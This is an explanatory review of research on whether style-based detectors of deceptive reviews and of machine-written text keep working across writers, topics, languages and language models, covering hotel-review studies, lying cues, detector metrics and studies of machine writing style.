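# Do style-based detectors of deceptive and machine-written text keep working when the writer, the language or the language model changes?

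## What a style-based detector measures

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style through features that a program can count, such as word frequencies, sentence length, punctuation and grammar. Scholars have used it since the nineteenth century, mainly to settle who wrote a disputed text. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, recount how two analysts used it in 2013 to name J.K. Rowling as the likely author of a novel published under a pseudonym. Some style-based detectors use the same measurements to look for deceptive text, meant to make a reader believe what its author does not believe. Others look for text from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both kinds often score very well on texts that resemble their training data. How well they work on other texts is disputed, partly because of confusion about what they measure.

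### Three hotel reviews

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, compared 400 real TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels with 400 positive reviews, each invented by a different recruit. In one invented review, reproduced in Science News' *In online reviews, patterns in vocabulary can betray deceit*, the writer thanks the front desk for sending up extra glasses in under ten minutes and ends with "I will recommend Monaco to anyone who will be staying in the Chicago area." Human judges did little better than chance at telling real reviews from invented ones, while the best program got almost 90% right.

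Twelve years later, in *I Slept Like a Baby*, Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT-3.5 write 400 positive reviews of the same 20 hotels. One review contains the line "The bed was comfortable and I slept like a baby every night".

A third review might be an honest account by a real guest who wrote in clumsy English and had a language model tidy the text before posting. Detectors handle such text badly. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had language models polish 300 human texts (speeches, paper abstracts and four other types) to varying degrees. In one blog post, the lightest polish changed only some commas, a few capitals and a handful of words. GLTR, an early detector of machine text, flagged about 7% of the original texts and 41% of those that GPT-4o had polished this lightly. The effect was much smaller in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of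 Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), a similar study in Arabic. With GPT-4o as the detector, about 5% of articles were wrongly flagged as machine-written after light polishing by LLaMA-3 70B, and polishing by other models made little difference.

A detector might be meant to identify lying authors, false text or machine-written text. The recruit's invention is false, and its author is lying, but no machine wrote it. ChatGPT's review fits all three descriptions once somebody posts it as a guest's experience. The polished review is honest and accurate but was written with a machine's help, so whether flagging it is a mistake depends on what the detector is meant to identify.

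Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, define deception as a mismatch between what authors claim and what they believe, whether or not the claim is true. Someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth, but writes the opposite to look educated, is deceiving the reader with a true sentence. A sincere mistake is false but not deceptive. Gröndahl and Asokan add that a fake reviewer may sincerely think the hotel excellent, in which case the lie is the implied claim to have been there. They argue that the deception in machine-written reviews concerns identity, because the text passes for a person's. Giorgi and colleagues call such reviews "inherently deceptive", since a chatbot cannot stay anywhere. Calling them deceptive does not require crediting ChatGPT with beliefs, because the person who posts the review can be the liar.

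The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bars businesses from creating, selling or buying reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether the reviewer used the product, or what the experience was. These criteria do not depend on whether software produced the wording, so an honest review polished with software meets them.

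The same problem arises with news, which Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) divide into four categories in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*.

| | Real news | Fake news |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | A reporter's accurate article | A story that a person made up |
| Machine-written | A true article that a language model paraphrased | A story that a language model made up |

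Provenance detection means deciding between the table's rows, or who or what wrote a text. Veracity detection means deciding between its columns, or whether what the text says is true. Su and colleagues point out that much earlier research treated the whole bottom row, all machine-written text, as fake. That was defensible when mostly propagandists had a use for automatic articles, but reputable news agencies now draft with language models too. A detector trained on the old assumption can score well by recognising machine-written text without learning anything about falsehood, and Su and colleagues found this shortcut in their own experiments. The table also leaves out what the writer believes, so a reporter's article that repeats a source's error in good faith falls in the "fake" column even though the reporter didn't lie.

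### From text to verdict

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of machine-written text that is a good one to examine because all of its parts can be inspected.

The detector first turned each text into 38 numerical features. Some were counts of words, paragraphs or punctuation marks. Others were calculated, including the number of different words divided by the total, the spread of sentence lengths, the share of pronouns, and how far a standard compression program could shrink the file. In PAN CLEF, one of the two training collections, sentence lengths had an average standard deviation of 14.7 words in human texts and 8.6 in machine texts, and a grammar checker found 14 errors per human text and 6 per machine text. An automatic selection step then dropped the eight least useful features.

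Next come the weights. The researchers fed the remaining 30 numbers for each of 23,707 texts, with the correct label attached, into four standard learning algorithms. The simplest, logistic regression, gives each feature *x* a weight *w* and adds everything up:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀x₃₀

It then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the weights and the constant *b* until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. The algorithm gives a weight to any feature that helps separate the two groups of texts, without any information about why that feature goes with a label.

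In Ott and colleagues' hotel study, the features that the detector learned to weight most towards honesty included "location", "on", "helpful" and the closing bracket. "Luxury", "husband", "my" and "Chicago" counted towards lying. The researchers inferred that real guests are more specific about space, and that people who invent reviews write more about things outside the hotel, such as the people they supposedly travelled with. "Chicago" is probably on the dishonest list because an inventor who knows little beyond a hotel's name and city will use both. A language model has no memory of the hotel either, and in *MAiDE-up* (2024), a comparison of real and GPT-written hotel reviews in several languages, the English machine reviews also mentioned city names more often. The same cue can therefore point to a liar in one dataset and a machine in another, and a user cannot tell which from the count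 alone.

The detector's last step is to compare its score with a threshold. When Pudasaini and colleagues combined their four algorithms, they averaged the four scores and labelled a text machine-written if the average passed 0.5. Saha and Feizi instead searched for the threshold that made each detector most accurate. Either way, someone chose the threshold, and a user who sees only the verdict "AI-generated" can't tell what it was or how close the score came to it.

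### Counted features, learned features and word probabilities

Hand-counted features, such as sentence length or the number of pronouns, have the advantage that a person can inspect them. Alternatively, a neural network can find its own features. A developer takes a language model already trained on a large amount of text, often RoBERTa, and fine-tunes it, which means adjusting its internal weights on labelled examples until it sorts them correctly. The network can pick up subtler patterns than any hand-made list would contain, but it can also pick up the topic, the formatting or a recurring hotel name, and finding out which of these it uses takes a separate investigation.

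Zero-shot detectors skip the labelled training. They use the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every word given the words before it. Text from such models tends to consist of words that a similar model finds likely, and people make odder choices. A common summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wordᵢ | preceding words))

If a language model gave every word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity would be 20. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. GLTR and the later DetectGPT and Binoculars all use word probabilities. These detectors still need a threshold, and their scores depend on which model supplies the probabilities. Saha and Feizi group commercial services such as GPTZero and Pangram separately in their comparison. With watermarking, the developer plants a hidden signal in the model's output, so detection doesn't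 depend on natural style.

### Counting the errors

A detector's true positive rate is the share of machine-written (or deceptive) texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written (or honest) texts that it wrongly flags. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector would flag about 100 of 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves.

The chance that a flag is correct also depends on what share of the texts are machine-written. Suppose the true positive rate is 80% and the 10,000 honest essays come with 500 machine-written ones. The detector flags 400 essays correctly and 100 wrongly, so one flag in five is false. With only 100 machine-written essays, it flags 80 correctly and still flags 100 wrongly, so more than half of the flags are false.

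Researchers often report the F1 score instead, which is the harmonic mean of precision (how many flags are right) and recall (another name for the true positive rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the PAN CLEF benchmark, Pudasaini and colleagues' best detector reached an F1 of 97.3 out of 100, compared with 98.9 for the winning fine-tuned language model and 86.6 for Binoculars. Its false positive rate was 6%, so it would wrongly flag about 600 of every 10,000 human-written texts.

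On their other benchmark, COLING, which had 10,000 test texts, their best detector correctly flagged 6,141 machine texts and missed 139, but it also wrongly flagged 2,753 human texts and correctly passed only 967. Its F1 was about 81, yet its false positive rate was 74%, or roughly three in every four human texts. Flagging every text would have given an F1 of 77. F1 doesn't count correctly cleared human texts, so it can look respectable even when a detector clears hardly any. The more informative studies therefore fix the false positive rate, usually at 1%, and report the true positive rate at that level.

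### Artefacts and shifts

A stylistic artefact is a style feature that separates the classes in the training data because of how those data came about, not because of the property the detector is meant to find. Paragraph count was the most influential feature in the COLING detector. The median was one paragraph for both the machine texts it caught and the human texts it wrongly flagged, compared with 17 for the human texts it cleared. Since the program counts paragraphs by line breaks, an essay would move towards "machine" if a web form removed its line breaks, even if the words stayed the same.

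In-domain testing, on held-out texts from the training dataset, cannot expose an artefact, because the held-out texts share it. Cross-domain testing, on texts from another dataset, sometimes can. Any difference between the texts a detector learned from and the texts it later judges is a distribution shift, and there are several ways to get one:

- New writers. A detector that learned from crowd workers' inventions meets professional fake reviewers, who may know the product well.
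- A new topic. "Chicago" and "luxury" are not much help with reviews of dentists.
- Another language. In *MAiDE-up* the machine reviews were generally more descriptive than the real ones, but in German it was the other way round and in Korean there was no significant difference.
- A different generator, meaning the particular language model version, with its prompt and settings, that produced the text. Giorgi and colleagues measured how far apart machine and honest human reviews lay on an estimate of the author's empathy, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 0.43 with settings meant to encourage variety, 0.55 with default settings, and GPT-4 only 0.19, though the GPT-4 reviews also came from a different prompt and were half as long.
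- The passage of time, which changes how people write and what they write about even if the software stays the same.
- Deliberate disguise. A liar can copy the manner of honest reviews, and a humanizer can rewrite machine text so that detectors take it for human writing.

### What a quirk is evidence of

Giorgi and colleagues' results depended heavily on which reviews they compared. They estimated thirteen traits from each review, such as the author's apparent age, gender and personality, and trained a classifier on them. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random text from one class above a random text from the other, where 0.5 is guessing. Distinguishing ChatGPT's reviews from honest human ones gave an AUC of 0.966, while distinguishing deceptive human reviews from honest ones with the same features gave 0.678. The paper presents the higher figure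 as a result about truthful and deceptive language, but every ChatGPT review in the data was made up, so the classifier could have reached that figure by recognising ChatGPT's writing. The comparison between human reviews isolates lying from machine authorship, and its lower AUC shows that these traits are a weak signal of lying.

ChatGPT's stylistic signal was strong and real, but it came from one generator with particular settings. These included penalties on repeating words, which directly alter the word frequencies that a stylometric program counts.

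A stylistic quirk of one model is evidence that this model wrote a text, but it may not be evidence of machine authorship in general, and by itself it is not evidence of deception. For example, with invented numbers, a phrase might occur in 3% of one model's reviews and 0.1% of people's. The phrase is thirty times as common in the model's reviews, so it is strong evidence for a reader deciding between that model and a person. If the next model uses it in 0.1% of its reviews, the phrase cannot distinguish that model from a person. If the first model uses it in 3% of both its true and its false reviews, the phrase doesn't help determine whether a given review is true. A review site might still treat machine style as suspicious by assuming that most machine-written reviews are fake, but that is an assumption about how people use the software, and it becomes weaker as more honest guests use it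 to polish their reviews.

People who expect style to reveal lies argue that inventing an experience takes more effort than remembering one and supplies fewer details, so the two kinds of account should differ in ways a program can count. Those who expect style to reveal machine text argue that language models share patterns of wording across topics, and that regular retraining can keep detectors up to date as these patterns change. Velutharambath and colleagues think past success at detecting deception came largely from artefacts of data collection, and Pudasaini and colleagues conclude much the same about detectors of machine text. Gröndahl and Asokan find no trace of deception that holds regardless of content, but say style cues may help within a single domain, particularly when combined with information about how the author behaves on the site.

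## The case that lying changes how people write

The idea that liars reveal themselves by how they talk is at least as old as Freud. *Lying Words* (Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2003) retells his story of a doctor who told a rich patient with a long illness, "I hope you will not soon leave your bed." By 1974 researchers were counting liars' words on a mainframe computer. A liar can use any word that an honest person can, so it isn't obvious why the counts should differ. Psychologists have proposed several reasons, which lead to different cues.

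### Four theories and their cues

One reason to expect lying to change how people write is that it takes more mental effort than telling the truth. A liar has to invent an event rather than recall one, keep it consistent with earlier statements and with whatever the listener may know, hold back the truth, and watch how the listener reacts. Psychologists call this extra effort cognitive load and expect it to leave less capacity for language, so lies should be shorter, with simpler sentences and a less varied vocabulary. Lies should also contain fewer "exclusive" words such as "but", "except" and "without", because these separate what happened from what didn't and the speaker has to keep track of both. Newman and colleagues expected more verbs of motion, since "I walked home" is easier to invent than an explanation of why the speaker didn't take the usual bus. The theory suits speech better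 than writing, because someone typing a fake review can pause and revise. Velutharambath and colleagues note that the effect is weaker in text.

Liars may distance themselves from what they say because they feel uneasy or have no experience to speak from. Saying "I" marks a statement as one's own, so liars should use "I", "me" and "my" less, and "he", "she" and "they" more. Their unease should also produce more words for negative emotions. Pennebaker gives the popular version in UT Austin's *Word Choice Detects Everything from Love to Lies to Leadership*: "People who are lying tend to not use the word 'I.'"

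The psychologists Johnson and Raye proposed reality monitoring in 1981 to explain how people distinguish their memories of real events from their memories of imagined ones. Real memories come with sights, sounds, places and times, while imagined ones carry more traces of the thinking that produced them. Deception researchers extended this to other people's stories and predicted that invented accounts would have fewer sensory, spatial and temporal details. They also predicted that lies would contain more talk of reasoning, but theorists disagree about this. People remembering a real event also reason aloud, for example when they work out its date from a birthday that week.

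According to the verifiability approach, liars know that details make a story convincing but that somebody might check them, so they avoid names, places and times that others could confirm and offer vaguer details instead. A fake review that dwells on the smell of the breakfast would look honest under reality monitoring, but the verifiability approach would not count the smell as evidence of honesty, because nobody can check it. Checkable details are harder for a program to count than pronouns, because whether anyone can check a detail depends on more than its wording.

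### Lies about abortion, friends and a stolen dollar

Newman and colleagues collected 568 true and false statements from 287 students in five experiments. In the first three, students argued for their real view on abortion and for the opposite view, either speaking on video, typing or writing by hand. In the fourth, students described four people they knew, two honestly and two as if they felt the opposite way about them. In the fifth, half of the students stole a dollar bill from a book as instructed, and then all of the students told an interrogator they had not taken it.

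The program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) used a dictionary of more than 2,000 words in 72 categories to calculate what share of each text fell into each category. The researchers removed categories that reflected subject matter, such as religion and death, and some that were rare or unsuitable, which left 29. They then trained a classifier on four experiments and tested it on the fifth, repeating this so that each experiment was the test once. The classifier was right 59%, 59% and 67% of the time in the three experiments on abortion statements, but did no better than guessing on the descriptions of friends (53%) and the denials of theft (48%).

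The researchers also fitted one equation to all five experiments together, using the five categories that had helped more than once:

honesty score = 0.419 × exclusive words + 0.260 × "I" words + 0.250 × "they" words − 0.259 × motion verbs − 0.217 × negative emotion words

Each quantity is how many standard deviations a text is above the average for its experiment. If a statement had an even chance of being honest, one extra standard deviation of exclusive words would raise that chance to about 60%. Four of the five signs match the predictions. The exception is "they" words, which liars used less. The researchers suggested that this came from the topic, since people discussing abortion have to talk about women.

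This equation produced the paper's best-known results, classifying 61% of all statements correctly and 67% of those on abortion. Human judges who read the abortion statements were right 52% of the time, mostly because they believed 71% of the lies. But the researchers tested the equation on the same statements they had used to fit it, so the tests on left-out experiments better indicate how accurate it would be on new text.

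### Paid fakes and the grammar of sentences

The hotel study by Ott and colleagues was closer to lying for money. The researchers paid recruits, all in the United States, one dollar each to write a fake customer review, imagining that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss had asked for it. This took them eight minutes on average. The researchers compared these with five-star TripAdvisor reviews of similar length, leaving out those by first-time reviewers because they were more likely to be fake. Matching the lengths kept the detectors from relying on length, but it also meant the study couldn't test the prediction that lies are shorter. The detectors were always tested on reviews of hotels that were absent from their training data.

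A detector that counted only parts of speech, such as nouns and pronouns, was right 73% of the time. Real reviews resembled informative writing, with more prepositions and conjunctions, and fake ones resembled fiction, with more pronouns and, mostly, more verbs. A detector that used LIWC's categories was right 77% of the time, and one that used single words was right 88% of the time. The program that got almost 90% right combined LIWC with single words and word pairs. The human judges, three students who read 160 of the reviews, got between 53% and 62% right.

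The psychological categories did better than the students but about 12 points worse than plain vocabulary. The weights inside the LIWC detector also gave the theories mixed support. Exclusive words and spatial words counted towards honesty, as predicted. But "I" was among the strongest signs of a fake, which contradicts the distancing theory, and words for seeing and feeling also pointed to a fake, which contradicts reality monitoring. Ott and colleagues guessed that fake reviewers stress their own presence to seem credible. Their conclusion was more modest than Pennebaker's and easier to defend. They held that no universal list of cues would do, and that a detector has to take account of the setting and the liar's motive.

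Feng, Banerjee and Choi (2012), in *Syntactic Stylometry for Deception Detection*, analysed grammar in more depth using a parser, a program that splits a sentence into nested phrases. It splits "The rooms are modern", for example, into "the rooms" and "are modern", then splits each part again. The resulting parse trees provide features such as how often a text uses each kind of split. On four datasets, ranging from product reviews to essays, these features consistently improved on detectors limited to shallower patterns of words and parts of speech, and they beat Ott and colleagues' best result on the hotel reviews. Sentence structure depends less on subject matter than vocabulary does, so this is some of the better evidence that lying affects style itself. But these features can help on all four datasets even if different structures distinguish lies from truthful text in each.

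### The pooled evidence

The same experiment often supports one theory and contradicts another. *On lying and being lied to* (Hancock, Curry and colleagues, 2008) analysed 242 transcripts of online chats and found that liars referred to themselves less, as distancing theory predicts. But the liars also wrote more words, where cognitive load theory predicts fewer, and used more sensory terms, where reality monitoring predicts fewer.

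Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2015), in *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?*, pooled 44 studies in which software had counted such cues, covering 79 cues in total. The detailed results are in Hauch's dissertation, *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (2015). Its effect sizes are the differences between the average truthful and the average deceptive account, in standard deviations. A positive number means that the feature is more common in truthful accounts.

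| Theory | Cue | Effect size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | Variety of content words | 0.48 | As predicted |
| Cognitive load | Exclusive words | 0.24 | As predicted |
| Cognitive load | Total words | 0.24 | As predicted |
| Cognitive load | Sentence length | 0.05 | No clear difference |
| Distancing | All first-person pronouns | 0.14 | As predicted |
| Distancing | "I", "me", "my" | −0.06 | No clear difference |
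| Distancing | Third-person pronouns | −0.10 | As predicted |
| Guilt and unease | Anger words | −0.27 | As predicted |
| Reality monitoring | Words about hearing | 0.17 | As predicted |
| Reality monitoring | Words about time | 0.03 | No clear difference |
| Reality monitoring | Words about space | −0.04 | No clear difference |

Of the explanations compared, cognitive load has the most support. It is disputed whether liars or truth-tellers express more reasoning, but truth-tellers used slightly more words for thinking, contrary to the usual reading of reality monitoring. The review doesn't cover the verifiability approach because the main papers on it came out after the literature search ended in 2012. Selective publication probably doesn't explain the positive results, because seven of the 12 cues on which published and unpublished studies differed had larger effects in the unpublished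 ones.

The effects are small, however. If both groups follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.24 means that a random truthful account contains more exclusive words than a random lie about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But a detector can combine many weak cues. If the cues are independent, their combined effect is the square root of the sum of their squared effects. The five largest in the table (content-word variety, anger, exclusive words, total words and hearing) would together give about 0.67, enough to classify 63% of accounts correctly if half were lies. Overlap between the cues would usually lower that accuracy. The 63% is close to Newman and colleagues' results and far below the near-90% on hotel reviews, so the hotel detector probably got much of its accuracy from something more specific than these general traces of lying.

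The averages also hide large differences between settings. Liars used "I" less than truth-tellers in face-to-face conversation (0.34) but more when they were not interacting with anyone (−0.22). They used it less when the subject was negative (0.27) and more when it was neutral (−0.25). Someone inventing a hotel review writes alone about a subject that isn't upsetting, so the higher use of "I" in Ott and colleagues' fake reviews fits this pattern. The distancing theory can still hold if the effect depends on the setting, but a developer would then need to know the setting to interpret a high count of "I".

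The effect of lying on length varies just as much. Lies were much shorter than truths when the subject was negative (0.54) but hardly shorter when it was neutral (0.04). The gap was smaller in typed accounts (0.10) than in handwritten ones (0.33), and in computer chats liars wrote more (−0.41). Some of these groups contain only a few studies, and the conditions overlap, so the exact figures are uncertain. Hauch judged such programs to be "far from being applied in real life".

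### Scoring a fake review

Ott and colleagues print two reviews of the James, a Chicago hotel, one real and one invented. The real one has 60 words and praises a location "within walking distance" of the sights and restaurants. The invented one has 75 words and begins "My husband and I stayed at the James Chicago Hotel for our anniversary." The hand count below covers one cue from each theory and takes "location", "area", "place", "within" and "distance" as the spatial words.

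| Cue | Prediction for the fake | Real review | Fake review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "But", "except", "without" | Fewer | 0 | 0 |
| "I", "me", "my" | Fewer | 2 (3.3%) | 4 (5.3%) |
| Spatial words | Fewer | 3 (5.0%) | 2 (2.7%) |
| Checkable details beyond the hotel's name and city | Fewer | 1 | 0 |

Exclusive words don't separate the fake review from the real one, pronouns differ in the opposite direction from the one predicted, and the other two cues are each right by a single item. Reviews are short, so one word more or less can reverse a result. Counting mentions of Chicago is cruder but separates the pair better, with three in the fake review and none in the real one.

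### From "Chicago" to a general description

In November 2025, Qu, Guo and Wang asked in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* whether such odd clues reflect broader writing habits. They trained a simple word-based classifier on 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them fake, and kept the 30 words that ranked among the most predictive in all ten rounds of training. They then asked four language models what might explain these words, and the answers yielded nine general descriptions. These linked "Chicago" to a tendency for fake reviews to use prominent place or brand names, "husband" and "vacation" to staged family stories, and "street" and "river" to real guests' mentions of concrete landmarks.

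Language models can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, so the researchers tested the descriptions by adding them to the prompt. All four models got better at spotting fake Chicago reviews. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, went from an F1 of 59 to 66, still well short of the word-based classifier's 88. The test is weak because the 30 words came from the same reviews.

The second test used 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, again half fake. The researchers turned each description into a number by having another language model calculate how probable a review's wording would be after an instruction to write a review fitting that description. They trained three detectors on the Chicago reviews and applied them to these. The counts below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

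| Features | Fakes caught, of 240 | Real reviews wrongly flagged, of 240 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 143 | 28 | 74.0% |
| Descriptions only | 206 | 102 | 71.7% |
| Both | 160 | 26 | 77.9% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that the descriptions carry over to new cities better than the words do. On their own, the descriptions had a higher F1 because they flagged far more reviews, including 102 real ones, and their accuracy was slightly lower. The combined detector is better evidence, since it caught 17 more fakes than the words alone with two fewer false alarms. The researchers also found that city names were among the strongest signs of a fake when they trained a classifier on the other three cities. A description such as "names the city" is more useful than the word "Chicago" for catching a fake review of a Houston hotel.

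However, moving from Chicago to Houston is a small change for a detector. Both collections consist of hotel reviews, with fakes written by crowd workers and real ones by travellers, and Qu and colleagues tested nothing outside that domain. A student lying about their views on abortion would have no hotel to name, and a manager writing fake reviews of their own hotel could describe the building in detail.

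## The case that language models write in a recognisable style

Millions of people lie, each in their own words and for their own reasons, which may be why the cues to lying are so weak. Machine-written text comes from far fewer sources. When many people ask the same chatbot for a hotel review, the same model writes every reply, so its stylistic patterns appear in all of them. Each model should therefore have a style of its own. The stronger claim is that different models share a style, which would let a detector recognise text from a model absent from its training data.

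### Probable words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score *s*, and a procedure called decoding uses the scores to choose one. The usual method picks each token with a probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely. A token that is six times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is about thirteen times as likely at 0.7. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which at a setting of 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

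These settings alone would make machine-written text differ from human text. If the model's predictions matched how people write, a person would choose a word from the discarded tenth up to 30 times in a 300-word text, while the machine would never choose one.

Two projects from 2019 exploited this. GLTR ran a text through a language model and coloured each word by its rank among the model's predictions, from green for the top ten to purple for words outside the top thousand. The colours raised the share of machine texts that human readers spotted from 54% to 72%. Zellers and colleagues, in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, and turned the same model into a detector. It separated Grover's articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. They found that this was partly because of how Grover chose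 its words. Sampling from all possible words lets odd choices accumulate, while excluding the unlikely ones leaves them missing from the text, and a similar model can detect either pattern. But Grover's detector had trained on Grover's own articles, so its success showed only that one generator's writing could be distinguished from human writing.

### The assistant's manner

Decoding is probably not the main source of style in current models. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had 16 models continue human-written British texts, ranging from news to romance fiction, from their first 500 words, and compared each continuation with what the human author had written next. Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 had no systematic effect on style, although one version of GPT-3.5 came close to human writing at 1 and was among the models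 furthest from it at 0.

The comparison used the linguist Douglas Biber's 1988 method, which combines 67 grammatical features into six scales. One scale runs from involved writing, which is chatty and full of "I" and "you", to informational writing. Another runs from phrases that depend on the situation, such as "over there", to explicit references that any reader can follow. All the models shifted towards explicit reference, many of them strongly, and most also shifted towards informational writing.

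This is good evidence of a shared direction. Biber derived the scales from human writing decades before these models existed, so he could not have fitted them to the models' quirks. However, these results are averages over a whole collection, and an average shift can be too small to identify a single text. Some models also stayed very close to the original style.

The training that follows the base model stage is a likely cause of this style. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and usually to produce answers that people, or another model, prefer when they compare several. If the judges slightly favour tidy, complete and friendly answers, training pushes the model that way on every topic. The best imitator of human writing in English was the base version of Llama 3.1, whose continuations differed from the human ones about as much as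 the two halves of a human text differ from each other. An old base model, davinci-002, also did well. After instruction training, some of Llama's continuations scored almost the same on two of the scales, whatever text they were continuing. Llama's base version continued a memoir passage about the word "hope" in the author's plain style, while GPT-4.5 called hope "brave, grounding, life-giving".

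The comparison can't isolate the effect of training on preferences, because the base models continued the text without instructions while the others needed a written instruction to do so, and instructions affect style a lot. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to that of GPT-3.5 with short instructions. So the shared style may mostly be that of the helpful assistant that companies train and instruct their models to be. A detector could learn that style and still miss text from a base model.

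### Fourteen features and eight models

The most detailed search for a common core is from August 2026. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared about 5,000 human texts with about 40,000 from eight models. The texts were Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. The researchers measured 14 features and trained the same kind of simple classifier as Pudasaini and colleagues, logistic regression. Three features mattered most when they pooled all the texts:

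- Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.
- Entropy is −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), where p(w) is the share of the passage that consists of the word *w*. It is high when a passage spreads its words evenly and low when a few words dominate.
- Burstiness is the standard deviation of the word counts divided by their mean. (The detector GPTZero uses the same name for something else, the variation in perplexity across a text.)

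"The bed was soft and the room was quiet" has nine words, seven of them distinct, and for it these come to 0.78, 2.73 bits and 0.35.

On average, machine texts were two standard deviations above human texts in lexical diversity and one above in entropy. Models can prefer probable words and still use a varied vocabulary, because a word can be easy to predict from its context and still be new to the passage. Hauch found that liars, by contrast, use a less varied vocabulary than truth-tellers, so a detector that treated a varied vocabulary as suspicious would tend to clear human liars.

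The pooled classifier was right 91.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy of separate classifiers for each type of text ranged from 92.6% on scientific abstracts to 95.8% on stories. Accuracy varied much more between language models. In this table of accuracy by model, B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
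|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 98.2% (12B) | 98.1% (27B) |
| Llama 3 | 97.8% (8B) | 95.4% (70B) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 99.1% (7B) | 92.5% (72B) |
| GPT-OSS | 98.8% (20B) | 79.5% (120B) |

The larger model was harder to detect in three of the four families, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B was by far the hardest. Lexical diversity, the most important feature overall, contributed nothing to detecting that model, and the classifier relied mainly on burstiness and entropy.

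Each of these classifiers was tested on text from the same models that supplied its training texts. Shan and colleagues retrained the classifier eight times, leaving out one model each time, to check whether the same features stayed important. On average, about four of the top five features stayed the same. The study doesn't report how accurate the classifier would have been on the model left out.

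A smaller test on two commercial models gave 82.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4 mini. These figures may make the two models look harder to detect than they are, because Llama 8B also dropped from 97.8% to 80.7% in another of the study's smaller tests. The feature rankings cast more doubt on the idea of a common core, because entropy was not among the top five features for either commercial model. That leaves lexical diversity as the only proposed core feature that mattered for both.

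Lexical diversity has independent support. When Shan and colleagues split their texts into four groups by length, it remained the most important feature in each, which suggests that it doesn't only reflect the fall in diversity as texts get longer. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, had four other models write passages of roughly the same length as human ones in six genres. Their descriptive statistics show a higher average lexical diversity for the machine passages in all 24 combinations of model and genre. In Amazon reviews it was 0.79 for people and between 0.85 and 0.89 for the models. In novel excerpts the gap was narrower, with 0.51 for people and between 0.52 and 0.56 for the models. The models therefore share this feature, but in some genres the difference is too small to be much use alone.

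Models also write more like each other than like people when compared on features learned by a neural network. Rao, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Two Birds with One Stone*, trained a classifier on essays by people and by several models, then plotted the features it had learned. The human essays formed a separate cluster, while those of many models overlapped. But the classifier was trained on essays by those same models, so this result too doesn't show what would happen with a new model's essays.

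### When the machine only edits

Shan and colleagues also had three of their models edit human texts, using 31 instructions that ranged from fixing the grammar to making the text more persuasive. This produced 273,420 edited versions, 87% of which differed from the original in roughly 40% to 80% of their words.

Even so, the edited texts did not take on the style of generated ones. Editing raised lexical diversity slightly (an effect size of 0.24) and lowered entropy slightly (−0.28), whereas both were clearly higher in generated text. The effects also varied between editors, since GPT-OSS 120B raised entropy. The paper reports a large drop in the share of content words as the main effect of editing, but its breakdowns by type of edit and type of text mostly show increases, so that result is unreliable.

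The next table compares the 14 features with EditLens, a neural detector designed to measure how much a machine has edited a text. The percentages are true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Task | 14 features: AUC | 14 features: caught | EditLens: AUC | EditLens: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated or human? | 0.97 | 80.1% | 1.00 | 98.7% |
| Edited or human? | 0.80 | 17.5% | 0.97 | 76.0% |

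Editing does leave traces, but mostly ones that the 14 features don't measure. "Notably" was 27 times as common in edited texts as in human ones and "consequently" about 21 times, but none of the features counts particular words. The footprint in the paper's title comes from a machine composing a text, and it is a poor guide to whether a machine had any part in one. Detectors based on word probabilities can give quite different results on edited writing, as GLTR did on Saha and Feizi's lightly polished texts.

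### Student reports before and after ChatGPT

Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026) report a higher accuracy in *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*. They compared three groups of texts: 691 data analysis reports from an introductory statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University, 278 articles by professional statisticians, and 4,908 academic texts by four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The student reports date from 2021 and 2022, and almost all were written before ChatGPT existed. A classifier using 66 of Biber's features sorted the held-out texts into the three groups with 99.46% accuracy.

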